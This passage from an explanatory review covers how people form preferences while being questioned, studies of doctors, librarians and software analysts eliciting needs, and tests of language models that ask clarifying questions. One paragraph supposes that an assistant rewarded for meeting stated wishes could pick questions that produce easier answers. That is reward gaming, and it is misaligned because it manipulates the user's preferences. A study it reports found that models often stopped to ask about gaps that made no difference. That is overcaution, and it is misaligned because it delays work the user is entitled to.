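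*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) is about surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect the environment. It places the things people value on a scale running from groceries, through appliances, cars and homes, to clean air and endangered species. People have bought groceries so often that a price represents fairly well how much they want them. They have never bought an endangered species, so any price they give for one is mostly a product of the interview. The paper acknowledges that when researchers use these surveys for things that have a market, the answers roughly match market prices. This supports the view that people have fairly stable preferences about familiar purchases.

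People can also have stable opinions about part of a question and none about the rest. Gregory and colleagues describe a study in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group said how many times better or worse each death was than a loss of $1 million, and another group did the same with a loss of $10,000. Both groups gave almost the same multiples, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiples were 0.91 and 0.89, which work out at $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second.

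People seem to have had a ranking of the deaths before they were asked, but to have taken the amounts from the question. The woman might likewise be sure that the notes matter more to her than the desk, and the desk more than the curtains, without having any idea what she would pay to keep them. An assistant would then do better to ask her for a ranking than for amounts. But it needs amounts, or something like them, to calculate whether a question is worth asking. The earlier calculation for the study used −30 for losing notes that mattered and 6 for storing the papers. If the assistant had got those figures by asking her, a different starting point could have made them very different.

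### Why this differs from an overlooked concern

The woman had overlooked her concern about her father's handwriting, and her answer about it would be much the same whether the assistant, her uncle or a printed checklist reminded her. But when someone has not yet formed a preference, the person who chooses the subject and the options helps produce the answer.

The students in the gambling experiments had every relevant fact in front of them, and both they and the experimenters knew that only the odds and the amounts mattered. But the students had no settled view of how much weight to give each. So even if an assistant and a person agree completely about which features matter, the assistant may still be unable to work out what the person wants. An old friend who knows the woman well is not much better off, because the woman hasn't decided about the notes yet, although the friend might be better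 at suggesting options.

This is also a problem for the formal models, which assume that *U*(*a*), how good each action is for the person, is fixed before the assistant asks anything. If the woman wants binding when she has to choose and scanning when she has to name a price, the assistant must decide which answer to count. If its designer rewards it whenever she gets what she said she wanted, either answer can earn the reward, so it could ask whichever question is likely to produce the answer that is easier to carry out.

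A defender of the regress argument can draw heavily on this. When someone hasn't yet formed a preference, the relevance judgment behind the question also affects their answer, so the answer is a less independent check on that judgment.

However, an assistant can detect the problem without knowing much about the subject or what families value. It could ask the woman to choose between binding and scanning, then ask what binding would be worth to her, and compare the answers. If they agree, her preference is probably stable enough to act on. If they don't, the assistant can tell her so and let her think again. It would still need to know that binding and scanning are the options to ask about.

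In the interviews, nine of the 11 students revised at least one answer after the experimenter explained the inconsistency. But he became more and more directive with anyone who resisted, so he may have influenced some of the revised answers as much as the questions had influenced the original ones. Asking twice also takes twice as much time, so it is probably worthwhile only when the decision is expensive or hard to undo.

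### Standards for asking well

If people build their preferences during questioning, perhaps the asker should help them build well. Gregory and colleagues say that survey designers should work like architects, not archaeologists. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the metaphor with a "building code". They describe faults that can occur in constructing preferences, offer guidelines for avoiding them, and argue that the code should depend on the purpose of the questions.

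The purpose matters because anyone predicting behaviour has to include its faults. Gregory and colleagues give the example of a public vote on funding a project. To predict the result, a survey should cover anything that will affect how people vote, including considerations that shouldn't. An assistant is in a similar position when it guesses which binding the woman will click on in an online shop. But if it is helping her decide what to do with the notes, it should give her time and show her what each option involves.

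Gregory and colleagues list criteria for judging such questioning by its process, since there is no true answer to compare the result with. One is that the method should account for the many different things people value about a good, so researchers must first find out which attributes matter to people and then describe the situation in those terms. Another is that it should leave out irrelevant considerations. For example, people may want more compensation for a damaged habitat if a company they detest caused the damage, but the law may treat blame as irrelevant to the habitat's value.

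Both criteria require judgments of relevance, so a building code can't replace those judgments. The first is easier to meet, because researchers can ask people what matters, as Keeney did with the Seagate executives. The second requires someone with the authority to rule a consideration out. A court has that authority in a lawsuit about an oil spill, but an assistant doesn't have it over the woman's reasons. If she wants to keep all the notes herself because she is angry with her brother, the assistant might point out that the anger may pass, but it would overstep by designing its questions to keep the anger out.

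Doctors face a similar problem when they ask patients to choose a treatment. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, argues that if patients construct their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the usual defence of shared decision-making fails. According to that defence, the doctor supplies the information and the patient supplies the values. MacLean thinks the doctor is also helping to form the values and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. He gives no simple rules for this, but says the conversation has to be more involved and interactive than usual.

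The form of a question may suit some values better than others. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions are poorly suited to the ethical side of what people value in the environment. The same could be true of a dead parent's papers. The woman might learn more about what she wants by telling someone how her father used to read than by giving binding and scanning each a score out of ten.

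### Showing drafts instead of asking

Someone who can't say what she wants may still react to an example. Kim and colleagues trained language models to use such reactions, building on their formal model of a person whose wishes become more specific during a conversation.

To turn this into training data, they started from finished stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed everything each work did, such as including a tabby cat, then made the list more and more general and arranged the results in a tree. "An animal" might lead to "a pet", which leads to "a cat" and "indoors". A simulated user, also run by a language model, starts with only the most general wishes and can't discover "cat" before "pet". If the assistant's draft includes a pet, or the assistant asks whether she wants one, she discovers that wish at once. A near miss, such as a wolf, counts for less. After enough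 of them, she partly discovers the wish and can say only something like "maybe a smaller animal?"

The assistant earns one point for every wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for a reply that is too long. Kim and colleagues used these scores to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first trained both models to imitate the highest-scoring conversations, then to favor better replies over worse ones. Finally, they trained only Qwen on new conversations it had with simulated users.

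The table gives their discovery scores, out of 100, after five turns. The scores leave out wishes that all or none of the assistants uncovered. "Prompted" models had instructions to help users discover what they wanted but no extra training.

| | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, prompted | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama, trained | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
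| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, prompted | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Prompting made Llama worse on all three tasks. It mostly responded by asking clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. Qwen responded to the same instructions by offering concrete options, and did as well as before or better. CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, also scored below ordinary Llama on every task.

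In the simulation, questions can work as well as drafts if they name a specific possibility. "Would you like a cat?" reveals the wish for a cat just as well as a poem about one does, but "What type of pet?" fails because it leaves the user to come up with the possibilities. Kim and colleagues built that failure into the simulator by forbidding users to state wishes they hadn't discovered. The results therefore show that some models tend to ask such open-ended questions, but they are weak evidence about how often real people can't answer them.

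The training also helped the assistants discover users' wishes more than it helped them satisfy those wishes in the finished work. At the end of each conversation, the assistant produced a final version, and another language model checked how many of the user's most specific wishes it satisfied. In creative writing, the trained Llama uncovered more wishes than the ordinary one but satisfied slightly fewer, 28.4% against 30.0%. Trained Qwen improved from 30.4% to 33.7%. These figures exclude wishes that no assistant satisfied, which makes the percentages higher.

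Kim and colleagues then tested three versions of Qwen on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of them. Of the people who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for ordinary Qwen and 72% for prompted Qwen. If the groups were the same size, 84% is 21 people out of 25 and 80% is 20, so the trained version led ordinary Qwen by one person. Users of the trained version also tended to be satisfied earlier in the conversation, and the time they took varied less.

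Users of ordinary Qwen said that it followed commands reliably but repeated itself and changed little between drafts. Users of prompted Qwen said its options gave them ideas of their own, though some felt it wasted time before starting to write. Some users of the trained version said it had "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming or too alike, and one complained that it had removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

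A person would probably make the first of those comments if the assistant had anticipated her wish, but also if she had got the wish from the assistant and mistaken it for her own. The simulation can't separate the two cases, because every simulated user's wishes come from a finished work that existed before the conversation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their formal model, which covers discovering preferences but not constructing them. They looked for people who went back on a preference during the conversation and found only 4 among the 75, but this shows only that people rarely changed their minds once they had a preference. They might have settled just as firmly on something else if the first draft had been different.

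Drafts may influence people more than questions do. Kim and colleagues cite research on fixation, in which people who see a complete, polished result from an AI model find it hard to think of anything very different. They recommend working in small steps, with the person contributing throughout. By the same reasoning, the assistant in the study should show the woman a rough scan, a cheap binding and perhaps a plain box with the pages in their original order, before it spends money on any of them. But the assistant would still choose the three samples, and if it left out the box, she might never consider keeping the pages as her father left them.

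Researchers could test for this by randomly giving people with the same task different first drafts, then later showing everyone the drafts they missed. People who had discovered an existing wish should mostly want similar things after seeing all the drafts. If they still preferred whichever draft they saw first, the assistant's choice of draft would have partly determined what they wanted.

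## Studies of doctors, librarians and software analysts at work

Most people in the experiments so far were students answering a researcher's questions. Doctors, reference librarians and software analysts question strangers as part of their work, and they have to use the answers. Researchers have recorded some of these conversations. In a few studies, they changed how the professional asked questions, or compared questioners who knew the subject with those who didn't.

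### Asking patients what else is wrong

A patient who sees the doctor about a cough may also be worried about a mole but leave without mentioning it. In *Reducing Patients’ Unmet Concerns in Primary Care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether two open invitations from the doctor would prompt patients to raise such concerns. They recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a town in Pennsylvania, and 224 patients with acute complaints. Each patient listed their concerns in a survey before the visit.

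Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once a patient had described the main problem. One was "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other had "something" in place of "anything".

A trial compared ordinary visits to the doctor with visits in which the doctor asked about "something else" or "anything else". Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, meaning those the patient had listed but the visit didn't cover. The researchers couldn't distinguish the results of "anything else", the wording medical textbooks recommend, from those of ordinary visits. Neither question made visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the trial, reports that 37% of patients with several concerns left an ordinary visit with a significant one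 unmet. A 78% cut would lower that to about 8%.

Of the patients with more than one listed concern, 90% said yes when doctors asked about "something else" and 53% said yes when doctors asked about "anything else". Heritage's explanation is that "any" belongs in negative sentences. People say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a doctor who asks about "anything else" hints that she expects a no.

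If the woman answered as these patients did, and there was a 5% chance that she had an unmentioned concern, then by the earlier calculation an open invitation would be worth 1.62 with the word "something" and 0.95 with "anything". Asking subtracts 1 from that value, so the assistant should ask only if it uses "something".

However, these patients had written their concerns down before the visit, so the trial tested whether a question brings out concerns that patients withhold, whereas the woman had overlooked the papers. Heritage and colleagues also counted concerns that came up without having been listed, and neither question changed how often this happened. Patients may have already listed what they could easily remember, like the business students who added little when researchers simply asked them to review their lists. An invitation might help someone who hasn't just made a list to remember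 more.

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018) recruited 21 GPs in the south of England and 320 patients for the trial reported in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*. Some GPs asked about "any other concerns", some asked about "some other concerns", and the rest carried on as usual. The choice of word seemed to make no difference to the number of concerns patients raised.

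But a better question had little left to bring out. Of the 252 patients whose questionnaires allowed a comparison, only nine left without raising everything they had planned to. In the recordings of ordinary consultations, about half the patients brought up a further concern, or said they had a list, before the GP asked. "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" is also more awkward than the American wording. The study was designed to test whether a larger trial was feasible, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

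Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than its wording. Their own results give this little support, since GPs in the ordinary consultations tended to ask late, if they asked at all, and few patients in any group had unvoiced concerns. *Agenda-Setting Revisited*, a study of recorded visits, is better evidence. It reports that doctors asked for additional concerns only 32% of the time, and that asking about "concerns" brought up new matters more often than asking about "questions" and worked better early in the visit than late. Patients may be less willing to raise something new once they notice that the doctor is ready to finish.

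Asking a patient whether there is something else takes no medical training, but GPs in the British recordings also asked questions that drew on what they knew about the patient. They often asked about a specific issue because they knew the patient's history or had just seen the issue in the notes. A note about last year's blood test, for example, lets a GP bring up something the patient has forgotten. In the trial as a whole, 51 of the 252 patients discussed something they hadn't planned to, and some of these matters may have come from such questions.

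The patients had some useful knowledge too, because they knew roughly what doctors deal with. A woman with a sore throat and a sore knee can be confident that both are relevant to her doctor. It's less obvious to someone hiring help to clear a room that her feelings about old papers are relevant to the helper.

### From the request back to the need

Reference librarians have long known that people ask for what they think the library can supply. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels through which a person's need passes before a librarian hears about it. The *visceral* need is the actual need, which the person hasn't expressed even to herself. The *conscious* need is her description of it in her head. The *formalized* need is a proper statement of it, and the *compromised* need is the question she puts to the library.

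Suppose the woman has rescued her father's notes and feels uneasy whenever she looks at them. She then realises the pencil is fading and wonders whether anyone can stop it. She might write this down as "How do I keep old pencil notes from fading?" But she thinks of a library as shelves of books arranged by craft, so she asks the librarian where to find bookbinding. If the librarian promptly gives her the correct location, she will go to the wrong shelf for her problem.

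Taylor wanted librarians to work backwards from the compromised need. In an interview before the search, the librarian tries to find out five things:

- the subject
- why the person wants the information
- something about the person's background
- how the inquiry relates to the way the library organises its material
- what sort of answer the person expects or would accept

The librarian can ask why the woman wants a book on binding without knowing anything about paper or pencil. She needs only the general belief that people's reasons often reveal more than their requests, which she can apply to a question about tax law an hour later. This belief is a relevance judgment, so the regress argument is correct on that point, but it concerns requests in general and presupposes nothing about this woman or her father. The fourth point does depend on specific knowledge, because the librarian has to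 know her own shelves to see that the request won't lead to what the woman needs.

An assistant could use much the same list, asking about motive ("Why are you clearing the room?") and acceptable results ("What would make you unhappy with how it looks afterwards?"). These questions might have led the woman to talk about her father instead of furniture.

The evidence behind this advice is thin. Taylor took the four levels from his earlier theoretical work, not from studying librarians. According to a commentary on *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, he deliberately chose users and librarians from special libraries, where people's needs are often complex and each discipline has a well-structured vocabulary. These librarians may also know the subject well, which makes it hard to separate their skill at asking questions from their knowledge of the field. Taylor called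 for research into how librarians should conduct these interviews.

*ASK for Information Retrieval*, a 1982 design study by Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, starts from the idea that someone who needs information is in an *anomalous state of knowledge*, meaning that she can tell something is missing from her understanding but can't specify what would fill the gap. This raises Meno's problem, because a system that asks for her request is asking her to describe the thing she doesn't know.

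They proposed that she describe her problem instead. The woman might explain that her father wrote in pencil on cheap paper, that the boxes had stood by a window, and that the writing in the older ones has almost gone. She knows all this and doesn't have to guess which field would help. The system would turn her description into a structural representation, roughly a map of its ideas and how they connect, and then try different search strategies to resolve the anomaly.

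To test the idea, Belkin and colleagues collected people's problem statements and document abstracts, used text analysis to produce the structural representations, and evaluated both the analysis and the representations. This kind of test can show whether a representation accurately reflects someone's problem. To find out whether it helps the person, researchers would need to run her ordinary request through the same collection and compare the documents retrieved.

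In a follow-up, *Using Structural Representations of Anomalous States of Knowledge for Choosing Document Retrieval*, Belkin and Kwasnik sorted the representations by structure and gave each class its own search strategy. They had 53 real problem statements and, for 35 of them, judgments on a total of 250 documents, about seven per statement. From these they tentatively identified four features that distinguish one kind of knowledge gap from another. With so few cases, the classes are best seen as a hypothesis.

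Doctors already expect a patient to describe the pain rather than name the drug. This depends on a listener who can tell which details matter. A patient may mention in passing that her ankles swell in the evening, and a doctor will ask about her heart. The woman might likewise say that her father never read without a pencil in his hand, and think she was only reminiscing. Asking for the problem therefore reduces what the asker must know beforehand, but the asker still needs just as much knowledge to use the answer.

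### How much it helps to know the subject

Software analysts generally believe that it helps to know a customer's business before interviewing her. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo tested this in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* with 14 students on a master's course in Madrid. Each student had about 30 minutes to interview a "customer" about a planned system and 90 minutes to write a report. The researchers compared each report with a predetermined list of the 50 to 54 requirements, concepts and processes that made up the problem.

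At the start of the course, the students asked about a text-messaging service, which they could be expected to know, and then about the control system for a battery-recycling plant, which was probably unfamiliar. Three months later, after training in requirements interviews, 13 of them took part again, with a stock-trading system as the unfamiliar problem and a university enrolment kiosk as the familiar one.

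Two academics who had studied full descriptions of the systems played the customers. They answered every question as completely as they could but volunteered nothing, so the students had to ask about each item or fill it in from their own knowledge.

| Share of the list in the students' reports | Familiar problem | Unfamiliar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, customer A | 28% | 25% |
| Before training, customer B | 48% | 51% |
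| After training, customer A | 46% | 40% |
| After training, customer B | 85% | 62% |

Before the training, knowing the subject made almost no difference. Afterwards, it added 6 percentage points with customer A and 23 with customer B. When the researchers analysed all the interviews together, knowing the subject added about 7 points, training added 21, and having customer B instead of customer A added 27.

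Students did better on an unfamiliar subject after training than on a familiar one before it. They found 40% and 62% of what there was to find about the stock-trading system after the course, compared with 28% and 48% for the messaging service before it. The same students did both, so differences in ability don't explain the gap. Even with no training and no idea how a battery plant works, they found between a quarter and a half. They knew in a general way that a system has users who do things with it in some order, and apparently that was enough to get them started.

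These results call for caution. The students had practised as well as studied by the second round, and the four problems may have differed in difficulty. Ten of the 13 said they were familiar with stock trading, so that topic may not have been a good test of ignorance, although familiarity still had only a small effect when the researchers used the students' own ratings. Customer A was also the course lecturer. He gave his interviews in English, a second language for him and nearly all the students he met, while customer B spoke Spanish with native speakers. Language may therefore partly explain the largest effect in the study.

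The customers could also answer unusually well because they had just studied a complete description. They had no overlooked concerns or unformed preferences, and a student who asked the right question always got the answer. The woman clearing the study could not have answered as fully, because nobody had given her a list of what she cared about. The experiment shows how far training can replace subject knowledge when the other person knows all the answers and is willing to give them.

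One concept in the messaging problem appeared in all 14 reports, and another appeared in only one. The students presumably sent text messages every day, so people who know a subject won't necessarily think to ask about all of it.

Aranda and colleagues ran 12 quasi-experiments with 124 people to see what kinds of experience help people elicit requirements. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2023) reports that interviewing experience had a positive effect and general professional experience had a moderately negative one, though the effects differed between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

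### When knowledge narrows the questions

Knowing a subject should help an analyst ask better questions. *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) reports what final-year students at the University of Haifa thought about this after practice interviews and real ones with customers. The students made 222 statements about the benefits of knowing the subject and 17 about the drawbacks. Nearly half of the statements about benefits concerned asking more focused questions.

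A student who knows libraries can ask what happens when a reader returns a book late. A student who doesn't has to ask questions that apply to almost any system, such as how many people will use it and what their roles are. Hadar and colleagues compared students' questions and found that students without subject knowledge mostly asked general ones. According to Aranda and colleagues, though, the difference was small.

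The 17 complaints deserve more weight than their number suggests, because a student who never learned that an assumption was wrong would have had nothing to report. Nearly all came from students who knew the subject, since only they could have noticed the problem. One had skipped the questions that seemed trivial and realised later that the customer might have answered them differently. "I have basically decided the answer for the customer," the student wrote. Others found it hard to listen because they thought they knew better.

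Miyake and Norman suggested that experts ask little because they have no gaps to ask about. The Haifa student did have a gap but mistook it for knowledge. Aranda and colleagues raise the possibility that their own students may also have filled in answers instead of asking. The students' interviews about familiar subjects averaged about 24 minutes, compared with 30 for unfamiliar ones, although people who know a subject could also need less explanation.

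The software researcher Daniel Berry argues from experience that every team of analysts should include a "smart ignoramus", someone intelligent who knows nothing about the customer's business. Such a person has no assumptions to protect and will ask when something seems to be missing. Berry also wants at least one expert on the team to supply the facts.

Experiments on this idea have given mixed results. In one, 19 groups of three students brainstormed requirements, and the groups that included someone ignorant of the subject produced more ideas. But when the total reached 40 groups, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and the best groups were those in which everyone knew the subject or nobody did. In a much smaller test, four developers from a company and four outsiders produced about the same number of ideas, but the outsiders produced more new ones. In *The Impact of Domain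 Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, Niknafs (2014) still concludes that an ignorant member improves a team if that person has a background in computing, but concedes that the controlled experiments weren't conclusive.

An outsider's odd idea does no harm in brainstorming, where the aim is a long list, but an odd question takes up some of the customer's time and may make her doubt the analyst. Aranda and colleagues think this difference could explain why ignorance looks more useful in brainstorming studies than in their interviews.

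### What a trained asker brings

Analysts are trained partly in how to help a customer remember. Hadar and colleagues describe other researchers' techniques that work on any subject, such as asking her to go through events in order and then in reverse, or to describe them as somebody else would see them. An assistant could ask the woman what her father did when he came into the study in the evening, or what her brother would look for first if he walked in now. Neither question mentions papers, but both could lead her to them, unlike the questions about the date and the budget.

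Prompts tailored to the subject are usually more powerful, according to the same researchers, but an analyst needs considerable expertise to write them. Subject knowledge can also help an analyst decide when to stop. One study of analysts found that the most effective rule was to keep going until they had covered every issue on a mental list they had brought with them. How well this rule works depends on the list, and an analyst with a short one stops early and feels that she has finished, as the assistant did after the date, the budget and the furniture.

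The source of a good list depends partly on how often people have done the job before. Sutcliffe and Sawyer distinguish "brown-field" domains, for which collections of requirements and products already exist, from "green-field" domains, where there are few solutions to learn from. Clearing a parent's house is clearly a brown-field job, because so many people have done it. Someone asking on behalf of the first customer for an entirely new product has no earlier customers to learn from and has to rely more on general technique.

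None of this work measured all the kinds of unstated concern. The American doctors recovered concerns that patients had already written down, and the students in Madrid questioned people with perfect information. Taylor and Belkin dealt with people who couldn't yet say what they needed, but didn't test whether those people were better served. So the case for a well-trained asker who knows little about the subject is strongest when the other person already has the answer but hasn't said it.

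Askers needed to know the subject when the other person couldn't be expected to raise a matter themselves. A GP who reads the notes can raise it, and an analyst who knew that elevators need certification could have asked about it in the interview that Ferrari and colleagues describe, where neither side mentioned it. Knowing the subject also helped the trained students in Madrid, even with a customer they could talk to easily. Familiarity with the subject coincided with covering 85% of the list rather than 62%.

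But the assistant in the study did have beliefs about old paper. It assumed the boxes were waste, so it decided the answer for the woman, just as the student in Haifa had for a customer. Someone who had never cleared a house might have looked into a box and asked, "Why did he keep all these?"

An assistant can't easily set aside what it knows in order to ask like that. Hadar and colleagues cite experiments in which warning people not to rely on their knowledge of a subject did not help them get past a misleading clue. The assistant might do better with a rule to ask at least one question before dismissing a large amount of material as trivial. Most of the time, the woman would tell it to throw the material out, and she would have to be willing to put up with the unnecessary questions.

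## Tests of language models that ask clarifying questions

A language model starts a job with beliefs about it, as does an analyst who knows her customer's business. For example, the model has probably been trained on a good deal of writing by people who have cleared a parent's house, so it may have learned what they tend to regret throwing away. Researchers have built tests of whether models use such knowledge to ask useful questions.

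Most of the tests use the same method. To apply it to the study, researchers would list everything the woman wants, including to keep any papers with her father's handwriting. They would then delete that wish and a few others from her request. A *simulated user*, usually another language model, plays the woman. It has the full list and is instructed to answer truthfully without volunteering anything. The model under test sees only the shortened request, asks a limited number of questions, and submits a plan. A third model checks how many of the deleted wishes the plan satisfies.

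The researchers know exactly what is missing, so they can measure how much of it the model recovers. This would be very hard with a real customer. But someone has to write the full list first, and that person decides what matters.

### From real people to simulated users

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE) on 388 people. In GATE, a language model questions a person in ordinary language and then uses the conversation to predict that person's decisions. Each participant dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept as valid. GPT-4 spent five minutes with some participants, asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions, or making up examples for them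 to judge. Others wrote a short description of their preferences or labelled ready-made examples.

All the participants then decided a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said yes, it scored 0.8 for that case. GPT-4 often scored higher after a conversation than after reading a person's own description, and participants said the conversations took less effort. They also said the questions had raised considerations they hadn't anticipated, which is what the woman needed.

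The participants' reports can't show whether the questions reminded them of a concern they already had or gave them a new one. The predictions help a little, because a consideration that someone mentions and then ignores won't improve the score. But the researchers wrote the bread and email cases by hand, so a consideration could affect the score only if they had thought to vary it.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) replaced human users with programs so that a model could practise asking questions. GPT-4 invented 110 people, each with a short biography. For each person, it also wrote ideal answers to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. A small model, Mistral 7B, had to answer the same requests without seeing the biographies. For each combination of person and request, it held ten conversations with a simulated user, asking up to three questions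 in each. From each set of ten, Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable according to the original model. They trained the model on these conversations, then repeated the process.

Andukuri and colleagues' method doesn't require anybody to specify what a good question looks like. It counts a question as good if the reply makes the ideal answer easier to predict. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of cases. When trained on the questions alone, the model lost its ability to answer and kept asking questions, so they also trained it on answers it had written itself.

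*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses a similar method with details that people wrote. The researchers started from 479 very long photograph captions. A language model split each caption into separate details, removed between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into a short request for a picture. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asked questions and then wrote a full description. Its score was the share of the missing details that appeared in the description. The researchers then trained the assistant to raise this score.

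### Noticing that something is missing

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four models planning puzzles in which a person has told a robot only some of her goals. For example, she may want three blocks in particular places but mention only one. The models also saw the plan she expected the robot to follow, which gave hints about the other goals. None of the models asked a question before answering.

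This is weak evidence that models don't ask. The models were prompted to work out her goals and mark their final answer in one reply, and nobody was there to respond to a question. The earlier tests of deep research agents are better evidence because the researchers looked for whether the agents asked the user, and the agents still most often failed to recognise the gap.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found almost the opposite fault in more powerful models. They included tasks in which the missing information makes no difference. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment and the model doesn't know which of two apartments one member prefers. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on that preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the budget and commuting limits, asking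 about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

In these tasks, each possibility the task allows has a set of acceptable actions. If some action belongs to all the sets, the model should take it rather than ask a question. This matches the earlier result that a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action.

The main test had 4,320 tasks. The model should have acted in half of them and asked a question or proposed a change in the other half. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. It made 303 of its 321 mistakes on tasks where it should have acted, getting 14% of those wrong and less than 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet got 22% and 4% wrong, respectively. Both models nearly always stopped for important gaps, but they often stopped for unimportant ones too.

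The two studies' results may differ mainly because of their prompts. Sikes and Sreedharan's prompt called for an answer, which the models gave, while Li and colleagues listed asking among the permitted responses, and the models sometimes asked too readily. Li and colleagues' tasks also laid out the known preferences, so a model could identify which comparison was missing. Nothing in the woman's request showed that information was missing, so neither study tests whether a model would have thought of the papers.

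Prompts also made a difference within the apartment study. On half of the tasks, the researchers also tried more exact instructions about what a reply must contain, and asked for supporting evidence, such as the right action under each possible preference. Astra's share of correct decisions rose from 92.6% to 97.6%, and Claude's from 85.7% to 94.2%. Once the instructions were exact, a reminder that the model could ask or propose a change added little. The models could evidently work out more than they did by default, and writing out the possibilities may have helped.

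An assistant also has to notice when something is still missing after several answers. In the picture study, the assistant could sometimes decide when to stop, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details. The untrained assistant rarely asked anything, and the trained ones stopped too early, recovering 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail.

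### Choosing the useful question

That comparison also helps separate failing to ask from asking poor questions or misusing the answers, because an assistant that has to ask can't fail by staying silent. The table shows the share of missing details that each assistant recovered from a simulated user who answered every question. The researchers trained one assistant with simulated users like this and another with simulated users who might stop answering at any point.

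| | No questions | One question per missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

Forcing the untrained assistant to ask questions raised its score by only 13 points, so failing to ask wasn't its main problem. Training raised the score by about another 50 points, though some of that gain may have come from fitting more into each question, since the trained assistants' questions were more than 20 words longer on average. When assistants could choose when to stop, adjusting for the number of questions and the length of questions, answers and descriptions reduced the advantage from training to between 6 and 17 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a description that includes more recovered details is bound to be longer.

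Questions can follow sensibly from one another and still miss what matters. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated user who wants restaurant recommendations for a visit to Mumbai but doesn't mention avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, and then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from the region the user had named, and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth question. Each of its questions built naturally on the previous answer.

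Tsaknakis and colleagues also had four models play Twenty Questions. One program has a secret object, and the other can ask 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it. There were 20 objects in each of five categories, and the researchers told the guesser the category in only some games. The table gives the share of games that two of the models won.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Haiku, told | Claude 3.5 Haiku, not told | GPT-4o-mini, told | GPT-4o-mini, not told |
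|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Fruit | 90% | 7% | 93% | 20% |
| Landmarks | 93% | 18% | 93% | 13% |
| Sports | 95% | 30% | 75% | 23% |
| Weather | 92% | 55% | 95% | 57% |

The language models struggled mainly because they had no list of the 100 objects, so they had to find the right category among everything anyone might think of. With a list, seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions would have been enough to pick out one object, because seven answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, and the models had 20 questions. In the terms of the formal models, they lacked a good hypothesis space.

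Animals were the exception. Tsaknakis and colleagues explain that most of the models began by asking something like whether the object was a living thing, which quickly narrowed the search. The models did this by habit, without being told that it mattered, and it helped little with landmarks. The models in this study are small and now old, so newer ones may win far more often, but the game shows how much a single piece of information about what is relevant can help the same model.

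### Using the answer

An assistant can ask the right question, get a clear answer, and still do the wrong thing. Tsaknakis and colleagues classified the mistakes that models made when answering simulated users' questions on subjects such as travel, shopping and pets. In the most frequent mistakes, the model had discovered a preference but neglected or contradicted it later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in its final answer. In the example of the woman and her father's belongings, the assistant would be applying a preference only partly if it learned that she wanted her father's handwriting and saved his notebooks, but recycled the newspapers he had written on.

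Models did much better when the simulated user could comment on drafts. GPT-4o-mini satisfied every preference in 64% of its patent summaries without comments, and in 100% when the user could see a draft of each summary and ask for changes. The simulated user had a full list of its preferences, so it could point out any that the draft missed, whether the model had failed to discover them or had discovered them and left them out. The woman couldn't check a plan so thoroughly, because she has no such list to compare it with, though she might still notice a line such as "recycle eleven boxes of papers".

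Andukuri and colleagues tried to separate the effect of asking good questions from the effect of using the answers well. They gave the original model the conversations that the trained model had held and had it write the final answers. GPT-4 preferred those answers to the original model's usual ones only 57% of the time after two rounds of training, and 50% after three. The 72% came from a trained model that both held the conversations and wrote the final answers. This suggests that much of the improvement came from using the conversation better, even though the method rewards questions.

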